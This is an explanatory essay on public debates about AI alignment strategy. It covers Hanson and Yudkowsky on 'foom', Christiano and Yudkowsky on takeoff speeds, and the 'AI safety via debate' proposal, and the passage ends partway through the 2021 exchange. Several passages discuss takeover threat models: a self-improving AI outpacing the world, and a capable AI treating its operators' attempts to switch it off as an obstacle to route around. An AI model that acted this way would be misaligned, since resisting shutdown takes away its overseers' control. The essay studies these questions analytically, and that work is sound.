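# Long public debates on alignment strategy and why they rarely ended in agreement

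## What the debates were about and what agreement would mean

AI alignment is the problem of making a highly capable artificial intelligence reliably pursue what its makers intend. Since 2008 people who think hard about that problem, including some who think others exaggerate it, have argued in public about how quickly AI will outgrow human ability, how difficult alignment will prove and what anyone should do about it now. They argued mostly on blogs and forums, and at unusual length. The first big exchange, between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, fills some 400 pages of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky's conversations with several other researchers in late 2021 ran to 198,846 words, a figure that one reader quoted in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA Discussion*, the public question session that closed them.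 (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where Yudkowsky works.)

Few of the participants changed their minds much, although they began with a good deal in common. Hanson and Yudkowsky had shared a blog, and both expected machines to eventually think better than people. At a live rematch in 2011, Hanson agreed that growth could become very quick but called it quite unlikely that one project could pull far ahead of everyone else. He defended the same position in 2013 and returned to the subject in 2014, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a summary page on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this argument. Richard Ngo, one of Yudkowsky's opponents in 2021, concluded that more debate would probably hit "those same underlying disagreements".

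Ideal reasoners would not behave like this. In December 2008 Yudkowsky reminded his readers of a theorem about ideal Bayesians, who revise their probabilities exactly as far as the evidence warrants. Two of them cannot go on disagreeing once each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows it, and so on. He gave the example of a fair coin that has already landed. One observer says the probability of heads is 80 percent. Since a fair coin starts at even odds, a second observer who trusts the first can infer that the first has evidence favouring heads by 4 to 1. If the second takes this into account and still answers 25 percent, which is odds of 1 to 3, the second's own evidence must favour tails by 12 to 1, since 4 × 1/12 = 1/3. If the two sets of evidence are independent, the first observer should then move to 25 percent immediately.

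The calculation works only if each party trusts the other to weigh evidence properly. Without that trust, Yudkowsky wrote, the argument about who should discount whom "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise".

### Takeoff, alignment difficulty and strategy

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. "Fast" and "slow" describe how long it lasts and how smooth it is, but people have used the two words for very different lengths of time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose scale AI Impacts reproduces, called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and Yudkowsky's main opponent on this question, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

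If the world economy doubled in four years, it would grow about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent now. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore bring faster growth than the world economy has ever seen, and it could be over within a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that his argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. So the camps disagree less about duration than their terms suggest. They differ more over what happens just before very powerful systems arrive. Christiano expects weaker systems to have already transformed the world by then, while Yudkowsky expects the powerful ones to surprise a world that still looks fairly ordinary. Participants nicknamed his extreme case "foom", a very fast takeoff in which one AI system improves itself and overtakes the rest of the world. It would be driven by recursive self-improvement,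 in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems better.

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make a highly capable AI reliably pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is very hard. According to MIRI's summary of the 2021 conversations, he argues that any AI strong enough to do something decisive must search for plans that reach a target despite obstacles, and its operators' attempt to switch it off is one more obstacle. Ngo was more hopeful about systems rewarded for doing well on limited tasks, and expected them to reach superhuman performance in many kinds of scientific research.

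Strategy, including where to spend money and careers, depends on how suddenly AI takeoff happens and how hard alignment is. A funder who expects a gradual takeoff can pay for experiments on existing systems and correct course as stronger ones appear, while one who expects a sudden takeoff has to back work that will be ready beforehand, because there may be no near miss to learn from. If alignment is very hard, delaying AI development by a year may be worth more than a year of research, but if it is fairly easy, delay mostly postpones the benefits.

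The debaters' disagreements led them to conflicting advice about secrecy. Hanson wrote in 2008 that anyone who fears one competitor dominating all the others should want shared standards and leaky information, since both let the rest copy the leader. Yudkowsky's advice in 2021 included "promoting closure in general" and building the capacity to run large alignment experiments in private. A donor cannot sensibly fund both, and donors did ask about strategy. In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, who later led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called a meeting with MIRI's leaders. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he opened by saying that he and two acquaintances kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, but that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

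### Who argued with whom

Four exchanges make up most of the record. Participants' affiliations are given as of the time, and those for 2021 come from the introduction to the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*.

- 2008 to 2014: Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, on whether a single AI could suddenly overtake the world. They argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* and then in person, in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street.
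- 2018 to 2021: Paul Christiano, by then of the Alignment Research Center, and Yudkowsky, on takeoff speeds. Christiano published an article on the subject in 2018 and the two debated it live in September 2021. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, known for a method of forecasting advanced AI from comparisons with biology, joined them.
- September to November 2021: Richard Ngo, who had recently joined OpenAI, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, each in conversation with Yudkowsky, on alignment difficulty. MIRI released the last of the transcripts at the end of February 2022, as it announced in MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022).
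- 2026: Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed AI debate with Christiano and Dario Amodei when all three were at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky, on whether AI debate can work.

People also tried to settle the same questions in other ways. Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on the mathematics Olympiad, and the audience at the Jane Street debate voted before and after it. Others organised a judged essay contest and a controlled study of experts and forecasters.

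Yudkowsky took part in all four exchanges, so they are not independent samples of how such arguments go. Some of the persistent disagreement may come from his way of arguing, or from other people's reactions to it. One of his opponents wrote in the closing session of 2021 that the two of them did think differently about the future, but that their large difference in communication style probably mattered more.

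### What would count as agreement

"They never agreed" can mean several things. Suppose two surveyors inspect a crack in the wall of a house, and one puts the chance that the foundations are sinking at 80 percent while the other puts it at 20. A buyer who has until Friday to sign is listening to them.

The surveyors might talk it over and finish at 60 and 40. Convergence of this sort means that the debaters' probabilities move closer.

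Or they might stay at 80 and 20 but agree that their dispute depends on whether the crack is still widening, and that a gauge across it would show this within six months. They have then converged on what divides them and what would settle it. Whether the crack is widening is a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. The AI debaters and their readers often use the word. For instance, a commenter under the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* believed that Amdahl's law (a rule about how far the slow parts of a process hold back the whole) limits how much AI and the rest of the economy can add to each other. The commenter called this a crux because changing their mind about it would make a slow takeoff look likely.

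A debate can also converge in the sense that an informed third party can tell who is right, even if the debaters still disagree. Suppose the surveyors go on disagreeing, but one points out that the paint over the crack is ten years old and unbroken, and the other has no answer. The buyer now has good reason to think the wall has not moved in ten years.

Any of these can happen without the others. Two debaters can move closer because one is tired, or meet in the middle on a wrong number. They can identify the exact crux of their disagreement and still be 60 points apart. The buyer can learn the truth even if neither debater concedes anything.

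Someone who has to act on a debate mainly needs to be able to tell who is right. A house buyer whose surveyors disagree doesn't need them to agree in the end, and a gauge that takes six months to give a reading is no help if the buyer must decide by Friday. Funders, regulators and the managers of AI laboratories are often in a worse version of this position, because some of the observations that would settle a dispute about takeoff will only be available during the takeoff, after most of the decisions that depend on them have been made. Until then, they have to judge from the arguments.

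It is also the hardest of the three to measure. Anyone can compare two people's probabilities before and after a debate. But checking whether a judge (someone other than the debaters who decides which side was right) picked correctly requires the correct answer, and for most of these questions nobody has it yet. Counting the listeners who changed sides is a poor substitute. Hanson gained on Yudkowsky in the audience vote at Jane Street, but wrote afterwards that this probably showed little about him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

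### AI debate

People already steer AI systems partly by judging their output. This works for a robot's backflip, which a human judge may be unable to perform but can recognise. It fails when the output is too complicated for the judge to see what is wrong with it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed addressing this problem by having two AI systems debate. Both see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a less capable judge, usually human, decides which gave the most true and useful information. One wins and the other loses, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The method depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

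Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge, thinking of the weather, prefers Bali. The first debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to weigh every destination or consideration. Each debater picks the objection most likely to win, so a single line of argument between strong debaters stands in for the whole tree of possible arguments, much as an amateur can get some idea of which of two professionals is better by watching them play one game.

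A second, more exact example asks how many prime numbers there are up to some enormous number, far too many to count. One debater states the total for the whole range and the total for its lower half, which fixes the upper half by subtraction. If the overall total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too, and the opponent picks out a false one. The first debater then has to split that half in the same way. The disputed range halves each round, so a range of 2ⁿ numbers shrinks to a single number in about n rounds, and the judge can test that number directly. Irving and colleagues generalise this with a theorem from complexity theory. If the judge is a fast algorithm (one that runs in polynomial time), a debate with optimal play can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory however long it takes. Without an opponent,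 the same judge can only handle NP, the problems whose answers are quick to check given the right evidence. They offer this as an analogy and say that whether people judge well enough is a matter for experiment.

A dispute about primes can be narrowed until a child could check what remains, but nobody knows whether a dispute about takeoff can be narrowed in the same way. Takeoff and alignment difficulty are mostly conceptual questions, which people must judge by argument because neither experiment nor proof is available yet. AI debate would be most useful for such questions, since a judge with a decisive experiment at hand has less need of debaters. The human debates therefore look like a natural trial run for AI debate. In them, well-informed opponents argued about the same sort of question for readers who mostly knew less than they did, with no practical limit on length and a full written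 record. Irving and colleagues thought that adversarial debates between people were a useful analogy, and singled out courts, where experts explain details to juries who know nothing of the field.

The trial run differs from the proposal because nobody expects the debaters in AI debate to come round to each other's view. A debater who first argues for a holiday in Alaska and then says "wait, no, Hawaii" should lose, even if Hawaii is the better holiday, because the opponent's last point is unanswered. Irving and colleagues note that this would be unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn as they go. Hanson and Yudkowsky ended about as far apart as they began, but that is not by itself evidence against AI debate. Better evidence comes from the people who read the exchanges and tried to work out who was right.

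## Hanson and Yudkowsky on a sudden intelligence explosion, 2008 onwards

Hanson and Yudkowsky's exchange, which began in June 2008, is the oldest of the four, so readers have had the most time to compare it with events. Hanson had been extrapolating from the few great accelerations in economic history, and thought the next one could leave the world economy doubling about once a month. Yudkowsky posted a long preliminary objection on 23 June. They resumed in mid-November and posted almost daily until mid-December, with guest posts from the researcher Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. In June 2011 they held a live debate at Jane Street.

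MIRI collected the debate in a 2013 book by Hanson and Yudkowsky. The book also includes a technical report in which Yudkowsky restated his case, and a summary of more than fifty pages by Kaj Sotala. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, had asked Sotala to make sense of the debate. In 2014 Hanson responded to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a post titled "I Still Don't Get Foom", and in 2017 he and Yudkowsky disagreed about a Go program in a pair of posts. Hanson debated the subject again in 2024, with the podcast host Liron Shapira.

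On 18 November 2008 Hanson listed what he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed on: machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, it would matter more than almost anything before it, and somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". Hanson put it below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

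That gap is smaller than it looks. Going from 1 percent (odds of 1 to 99) to 10 percent (1 to 9) multiplies the odds by 11, which takes about three and a half bits of evidence, since each bit doubles the odds. Hanson said in the same month that he would be only one or two bits surprised if his own series of historical accelerations failed to continue. Two people who are three or four bits apart might reasonably hope to agree after a month of argument.

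### Yudkowsky's argument from optimization power

Yudkowsky began by defining an optimization process as anything that can hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. If you jumble the atoms of a car at random, you will almost never get something that travels, so whatever produced the car must have had a great deal of optimization power. Human intelligence has this power, and so does natural selection, which is far slower.

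Yudkowsky then distinguished the optimizer from the thing it improves. For most of the history of life, the optimizer hardly changed. Natural selection produced cats, which are immensely more complicated than the cycle of mutation, recombination and reproduction that made them, but cats did not improve natural selection. People invent sciences and machines with much the same brains as the first farmers had. Occasionally, something an optimizer produces slightly alters the optimizer itself, as sex did to natural selection and as writing and science did to human thought. He thought such events began new epochs.

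An AI that understood its own source code would be a different case, because it could improve its own ability to make improvements. Yudkowsky explained the effect with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, its position changes linearly over time, but if its speed is proportional to how far it has already gone (dx/dt = kx), its position grows exponentially. He thought that adding this kind of feedback to the observed history of optimization would give one of two results. Below some threshold, the AI would be too weak to improve itself usefully, which he compared to telling a chimpanzee to rewrite its own brain. Above it, the AI's intelligence would increase explosively, or "go foom".

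This does not yet show that the threshold is within reach, or that returns stay good once an AI has crossed it. Each further gain in intelligence might require exponentially more work than the one before. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had acted on the human lineage with roughly constant pressure and had not needed exponentially more time for each step. He added that the human brain is visibly badly made. Its neurons fire about 200 times a second, compared with two billion cycles a second for a 2011 laptop, and people fail simple logic puzzles.

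The last part of Yudkowsky's argument explains why one system would pull ahead instead of the whole world speeding up together. He said at Jane Street that AI projects were like species, which share genes only among their own members, because each team wrote its own code. In 2008 he had argued that even two AIs with the same design would find it hard to swap what they had learned, because each would have formed its own internal concepts, even of the same apple. So a system that improved itself would keep the gains, while the rest of the world's thinking would still happen in human brains, which nobody can directly upgrade.

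### Hanson's argument from past growth

Hanson opened the November exchange with the business plan of a hypothetical company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to spend millions on many rounds of this improvement, keeping the results to itself, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

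His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who had come closer to this plan than anyone Hanson knew of. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could be used to make better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. The team had the right idea decades early, a skilled staff and tools that helped it build better tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Most tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. Hanson thought the team failed because it had no such community, not because it was missing a few insights. He asked why, if UberTool is implausible, the same story should become plausible when the tool is an AI.

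Hanson based this view on his reading of economic history. The growth rate of the world economy had jumped three times, with the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry, by a factor of a hundred or more on his account. The first movers fared differently each time. Humans displaced their rivals almost completely, since other species could neither copy them nor trade with them. The gains from farming were split more evenly between farmers who spread out and neighbours who copied them. Industry gave Britain and northern Europe an advantage, but they needed a large trading economy around them and other countries could imitate them. Hanson thought leaks of information and shared standards explained why later first movers gained a smaller advantage, and that both would be stronger still in the next jump. He was therefore willing to expect an extraordinary acceleration, but one spread across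 many firms that sell one another parts and copy one another's ideas.

He also doubted that a mind owes its power to a few clever principles, and compared it to New York. Someone could build a city in the desert with better roads and subways, but hardly anybody would move there, because New York's strength is the enormous number of people doing particular things in it. He thought a new AI would be similarly empty and would have to get its knowledge and skills from elsewhere, most obviously from the economy around it.

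Hanson thought the most likely route to machine intelligence was whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to run a model of it on a computer. In 2008 he projected that this was two to six decades away and guessed that it would come before hand-coded AI.

### Where they met and where they missed

Some of the exchanges worked the way arguments should. In June 2008 Hanson took Yudkowsky's idea that changes to the optimizer matter most and worked out what it would imply about the past. If it were right, the biggest accelerations should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next biggest with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson found that of five main events in the fossil record between 3.8 and 0.6 billion years ago, perhaps two matched Yudkowsky's second rank and none matched his first. The first humans and the start of farming and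 industry seemed to have produced jumps of similar size, which also did not fit. Writing arrived at about the same time as farming but could hardly have caused it, since few people could write and what they wrote was little help to farmers.

Yudkowsky praised the attempt and said it had not occurred to him to derive such predictions. But he thought Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. Suppose a new kind of wolf burns 10 percent more energy and hunts 20 percent better. As it replaces the old kind, the land can support fewer wolves, so the population falls even though evolution has found a better design. Population and output come at the end of a long causal chain, and Yudkowsky wanted to measure how fast good designs were being found.

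This is a fair point about wolves, but it made Yudkowsky's theory much harder to check. Hanson saw this at once and asked why anyone should worry that the next change to the optimizer would cause a visible acceleration if past changes had not reliably done so. Yudkowsky needed history to support his claim about a future jump while denying that the best-recorded parts of history could count against it.

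Hanson's position also had a weakness. He meant his growth forecast to hold whatever the next great innovation turned out to be, which Yudkowsky found bizarre. Yudkowsky argued that a doubling time of one month was far too short if the innovation was a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQ, and probably too long if it was an AI rewriting itself at transistor speed. Hanson replied that he was giving an average over innovations he could not foresee. That average is a legitimate forecast, but someone who wants to know what self-improving AI will do needs a forecast for that particular innovation.

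Their underlying disagreement was about when to trust an abstraction. Yudkowsky accused Hanson of surface analogy. Hanson objected that everyone reasons by abstraction, and that the useful one depends on the purpose. To judge whether a hammer will fit in a tool kit, for example, you consider its volume and mass, but to hang it on a wall you consider its colour. He argued that no abstraction is deep or shallow in itself, and that the test is whether it has proved useful for the purpose. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the abstractions he drew from the study of economic growth, while Yudkowsky had mostly worked his out for himself.

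Yudkowsky replied that nobody can choose between abstractions without some idea of what causes what. Someone could predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other men have, or could predict it from the chemistry of the poison and the nerves without having seen a single death. Only the second method can be used to predict an event that has no precedents. His example of such an event was the origin of life, which nobody could have predicted from any trend in the previous nine billion years. He wrote that putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one class and calling them all singularities nearly assumed Hanson's conclusion.

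Neither could settle the dispute with his own method. Hanson's models had proved reliable for economies run by human brains, but the dispute was over what happens when human brains no longer run the economy. Yudkowsky's method can in principle handle a new case, but he conceded that his predictions from it were at best qualitative, and nobody had checked his particular version against anything, so he could be right about the method and still be wrong about AI.

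By the time they met at Jane Street, another misunderstanding had become clear. Yudkowsky kept asking whether a mind far better than ours was possible, and how much a machine might gain from speed and design. Hanson largely accepted that such a machine was possible. He told a questioner that a room-sized object from a thousand years in the future could take over the world, and that one the size of a mobile phone probably could too. He was asking whether one team could get there before everyone else. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson alternated between saying that nobody could cross the gap and saying that many people would cross it together. Hanson could have made a similar complaint, since the human brain's shortcomings don't show that a single team will be the first to improve on it.

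They also had no agreed line between "architecture" and "content". Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more deep insights were needed. Hanson said that if the improvements came as a million little pieces, he would call them content, whatever Yudkowsky might call them.

Hanson made the clearest concession of the evening when he accepted that brain emulation, his own favoured route to machine intelligence, could produce a version of the sudden jump. He said there was a sharp threshold, because an emulation that is almost right is useless and one that is right works as well as a person. If the last missing piece was the modelling of brain cells, and computing power was already cheap when somebody worked it out, one group could suddenly run great numbers of copies. Hanson agreed that this fitted Yudkowsky's fears, though he thought it relatively unlikely.

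### Two closing posts, two accounts of the gap

In his closing post, "What Core Argument?" (10 December 2008), Hanson wrote that people kept asking him to return to the core of the dispute, but "there's just not much there". He understood Yudkowsky to be claiming that an AI might go from insignificance to world domination in about a week. Hanson estimated that this meant growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would expect. In support, Yudkowsky had offered a comparison with the origins of life and of human minds, and some mathematics. Hanson saw no reason to accept the comparison and was not persuaded by the mathematics.

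Suppose an AI's ability x grows according to dx/dt = kxᵃ. If a is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If a is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and x reaches infinity in a finite time. If a is ½, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, so growth is slower than exponential. Hanson's objection to the mathematics was that real economies contain dozens of factors that speed one another up and many others that slow growth, and the total usually comes out near steady exponential growth. A model can produce an explosion if it includes only two factors that reinforce each other and ignores the rest. A real foom needs a feedback loop strong enough to overcome everything that dampens it, and Hanson had seen no argument that AI self-improvement was that strong.

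After a month of daily posts, Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's central claim, and Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Hanson had the numbers wrong. Yudkowsky imagined some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement (about 7 to 20 doublings) before it had nanotechnology, and further growth after that.

They then disagreed about how much a machine could gain by improving on human thinking. Yudkowsky said that it could go well past the human level just by correcting our visible flaws. He thought that scientists spend most of their time on red herrings and silly ideas, and that removing this waste would speed up the mental part of research at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. He was right that noticing a flaw is different from being able to fix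 it. But if the flaws are real, there is at least room for minds better than ours, which he had mostly granted already.

Yudkowsky published his closing post, "What I Think, If Not Why", the next day. He said he disliked listing his positions without defending them, but that he and Hanson could not discuss reasons until they were clear on what his positions were. He held that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insight. Much of the list had nothing to do with speed. Hanson had described a plan to build a world-dominating friendly AI as a declaration of total war on everyone else. Yudkowsky protested that the AI he had in mind would take its values from what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, that he had said so repeatedly, and that Hanson had probably not read all the posts. Hanson replied that many people would still see the attempt as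 an act of war.

Hanson thought he had heard Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden intelligence explosion and that it was missing a central step, while Yudkowsky thought Hanson had not yet heard the argument.

### Checking the predictions

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had expected the debate to be settled before any intelligence explosion occurred. But they had taken positions on several smaller questions, some of which had answers by the early 2020s. The table lists the clearest answers.

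| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people build an AI by typing in knowledge? | A promising approach | Almost no chance | Language models overtook the leading attempt without using its knowledge |
| Which comes first, AI or emulated brains? | Emulations, by a modest margin | AI | AI is far ahead |
| Can AI projects easily share what they learn and invent? | Yes, because designs will converge | Not easily, so gains stay local | Designs converged, and methods spread quickly |
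| What matters more, clever algorithms or computing power? | Cheaper hardware makes old methods work | Algorithms, by a long way | Progress needed vast and growing computing power |

The leading attempt in the first row was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project, in which staff entered facts about the world by hand in a logical notation. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that could modify itself but eventually stopped making progress, and he concluded that it had too little knowledge. Hanson thought this conclusion was reasonable. By 2011 he conceded that Cyc might still have too little content, or might have it in the wrong form.

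Yudkowsky was badly wrong about computing power. He guessed in 2008 that, with the right program, an ordinary desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as capable as a human one, and that a machine from 1996 might be enough. The successes that began in 2012 came from training neural networks on graphics processors, which let researchers build much larger networks than before, and the computing power used for leading systems then grew very fast for years. Hanson had written after the Jane Street debate that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously.

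About fifteen years after the debate began, one reader went through the whole book for claims that events had already tested, and asked how surprised a believer in each man's view would have been. The reader favored Hanson on three of the five fairly clear questions and Yudkowsky on two, and concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. The reader took this as a sign that Hanson's economic ideas, which had a record of prediction, had held up better than Yudkowsky's, which he had fitted to the past.

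A score of three to two is weak evidence for a general lesson. Two of Hanson's three points, on sharing knowledge and on sharing methods, are nearly the same, since both follow from most of the field settling on one neural network design. Counting them as one makes the score two to two. The reader also admitted to skimming parts of the book.

Other readers disputed individual judgments. One thought that the question of sharing knowledge should have gone to Yudkowsky, because laboratories mostly train each new system afresh and reuse little of what the last one learned. Defenders of the original judgment replied that engineers can attach a language model to a vision model, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their internal numbers. Critics answered that averaging works only if the two networks started from the same place, which is rarely true of rival companies' models. The answer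 depends on how one interprets "cognitive content", a term Hanson and Yudkowsky used in 2008, before such systems existed.

A defender of Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment about computing power, comparing what would happen if today's chips were sent back to 2008 with what would happen if only today's research papers were. The defender thought that researchers with the papers would have got a long way on the hardware they had, since people had little use for so much computing power until they knew what to run on it. That may be true, but it doesn't make the guess about desktop computers right, and anyone who had planned around that guess would have been surprised year after year.

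The hardest question to judge was how much an AI needs the knowledge that people have accumulated. In 2017 DeepMind produced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from the rules alone, by playing itself, and surpassed every earlier player. Yudkowsky said this showed that centuries of human Go knowledge were worthless, as he had told Hanson to expect. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, because Go is a narrow task and he had always allowed that a narrow tool could advance quickly without much accumulated knowledge. Large language models were later mixed evidence. They are the most general AI systems so far, and developers train them on an enormous share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view. But they absorbed that knowledge from raw text through a fairly simple learning method, without anyone entering it piece by piece, and Yudkowsky had told the Jane Street audience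 that the AI he imagined would take in a great deal of information from the internet.

In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed this as a win, saying that Hanson would not have expected anything like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, because Hanson thought each skill would need separate training. The reader who did the scoring searched the book for a passage where Hanson says this and could not find one. A critic replied that Hanson's admiration for Cyc implied much the same thing.

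Neither man seems to have described such a system in advance. Hanson thought machine intelligence would most likely come from emulation or the slow accumulation of engineered content. Yudkowsky's example of the kind of deep insight he thought would matter was the Bayes net, a diagram of causes and probabilities that plays little part in today's leading systems.

Answering all of these questions correctly would still leave the main one open, because nobody has yet seen whether an AI that can do its designers' work will leave every competitor behind. Recent evidence on AI speeding up AI research bears directly on that question, and it matters at least as much to Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff.

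### Hanson and Shapira in 2024

Shapira wanted to continue the 2008 debate, and prepared by reading nearly everything Hanson had published on AI risk. He said that in such debates he looked for the crux of the disagreement and did not try to win or convert his guests. They talked for about two hours. Hanson put the chance of AI doom at under 1 percent, and Shapira at about 50 percent.

Hanson got his figure by multiplying the probabilities of about seven conditions that must all hold for a foom to end in catastrophe, including that a system improves itself by orders of magnitude, that its goals turn out contrary to human ones and that nobody notices and shuts it down in time. Seven independent conditions at 50 percent each give a total of about 0.8 percent. Shapira objected that the conditions are not independent. If a system has improved by orders of magnitude and has its own goals, the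 chance that nobody stops it is higher than 50 percent. Suppose that two of the conditions have a 50 percent chance each and that, once they hold, each of the other five is 90 percent likely. The total is then about 15 percent. Whether the conditions are treated as independent can therefore account for most of the gap between the two men's figures.

The figures may also refer to different events. Hanson would accept some futures in which artificial descendants take over from humans and spread through space, and many people would call those futures doom.

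Shapira afterwards named two cruxes. The first was whether a single mind can become a vastly better optimizer than humanity. Hanson doubts this because he credits human success to culture, the spread and accumulation of many people's innovations. The second was whether economic data will give enough warning. Hanson judges AI progress by how many jobs it takes over, which had led him to think that human-level AI could be a century away. He expects there to be time to react when the trend speeds up. Shapira compared this to tigers watching the Industrial Revolution begin. Once the growth figures were alarming, the tigers would have had only a few decades to respond, but evolution works over hundreds of thousands of years.

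Hanson's and Yudkowsky's probabilities did not converge over sixteen years of argument. Hanson's estimate was below 1 percent in both 2008 and 2024, though on a somewhat different question. By 2024 Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic than the 10 percent Hanson had ascribed to him in 2008, and readers now report his estimate of doom as above 99 percent.

Hanson and Yudkowsky made some progress at Jane Street in identifying what divided them. They differed over whether growth would be local, and much less over whether it would be fast. They agreed that it could be local under one set of conditions, an emulation breakthrough with cheap computing power. But they never agreed on an observation that would settle the general question in time to be useful. Shapira's second crux makes this problem worse, because it is a dispute over whether any such observation will come early enough.

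Third parties could eventually tell who was right about Cyc, emulations and computing power, mostly from later events, but they still disagree about the rest. The dispute over Cyc is the one a careful reader could most likely have judged in 2008. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English word in the database with a random string of letters and seeing what knowledge was left. A chess computer would play as well as before, but he said Cyc would keep only a little arithmetic and logic, and nothing about the world.

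## Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff speeds, 2018 to 2021

Paul Christiano took over Hanson's side of the argument with "Takeoff Speeds", an essay he published on his blog on 24 February 2018. Like Hanson, he expected AI to change the world economy gradually, but his argument did not rely on brain emulation. He later told the blogger Scott Alexander that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

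Christiano's main argument is economic. If a company can raise a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, he wrote, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that would merely transform the world. The owner would collect six months of absurd profits, and investors look for opportunities like that. A slightly weaker and cheaper system should therefore nearly always come before an overwhelming one, and should already be earning a great deal by the time the stronger one arrives. He thought AI capable of producing 50 percent annual growth would precede AI capable of 100 percent growth by years, not by months or decades.

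### The doubling test

Christiano turned this into the test described earlier, under which a takeoff counts as slow only if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years.

If growth starts at 3 percent and the rate doubles every year, it reaches 6, 12, 24, 48 and then 96 percent. Over the four years from 6 to 48 percent, output grows by a factor of 1.06 × 1.12 × 1.24 × 1.48, or about 2.2. This four-year doubling ends before the first one-year doubling starts, so the takeoff is slow, although the economy went from ordinary growth to nearly doubling annually in five years. If the rate instead triples every year, to 9, 27, 81 and 243 percent, the first one-year doubling begins before output has finished doubling over four years. On a strict reading that takeoff is fast, though someone living through either would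 probably not care much about the difference.

The economist Tom Davidson's model, which Alexander reviewed in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, also describes a takeoff that is fast but continuous. It projects that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by value, to being able to do all of them, and will become significantly superhuman within another year. Alexander compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, which also has a continuous slope.

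The test can also give a misleading result after output falls. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts' wiki, looked for past cases in which output doubled without an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. The 300 years after 1300 seemed to qualify, since output doubled then and had not doubled over the previous 1,200 years. He did not count this case because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, and the 1,200 years ending in 1200 included a doubling.

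Yudkowsky was willing to be judged by the test. If an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as the first one-year doubling, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it. He expected growth to stay around 5 percent until everyone died.

### Yudkowsky's reply

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a response to the essay as he went through it, and he and Christiano then argued live until after midnight. Yudkowsky was already exasperated at the start of the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that weaker systems would come first but did not think they had to matter. He argued that a system with 95 percent of the technology might have far less than 10 percent of the effect. He asked which company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and which cryptocurrency had come a year before Bitcoin with most of the same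 ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Yudkowsky also thought that self-improvement had a threshold, like a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, shrinking to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, the reaction instead grows to about 22,000 times its original size, so a tiny change in design can determine whether a bomb explodes. Christiano had written that mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement. Yudkowsky answered that it might come only a month or an hour before.

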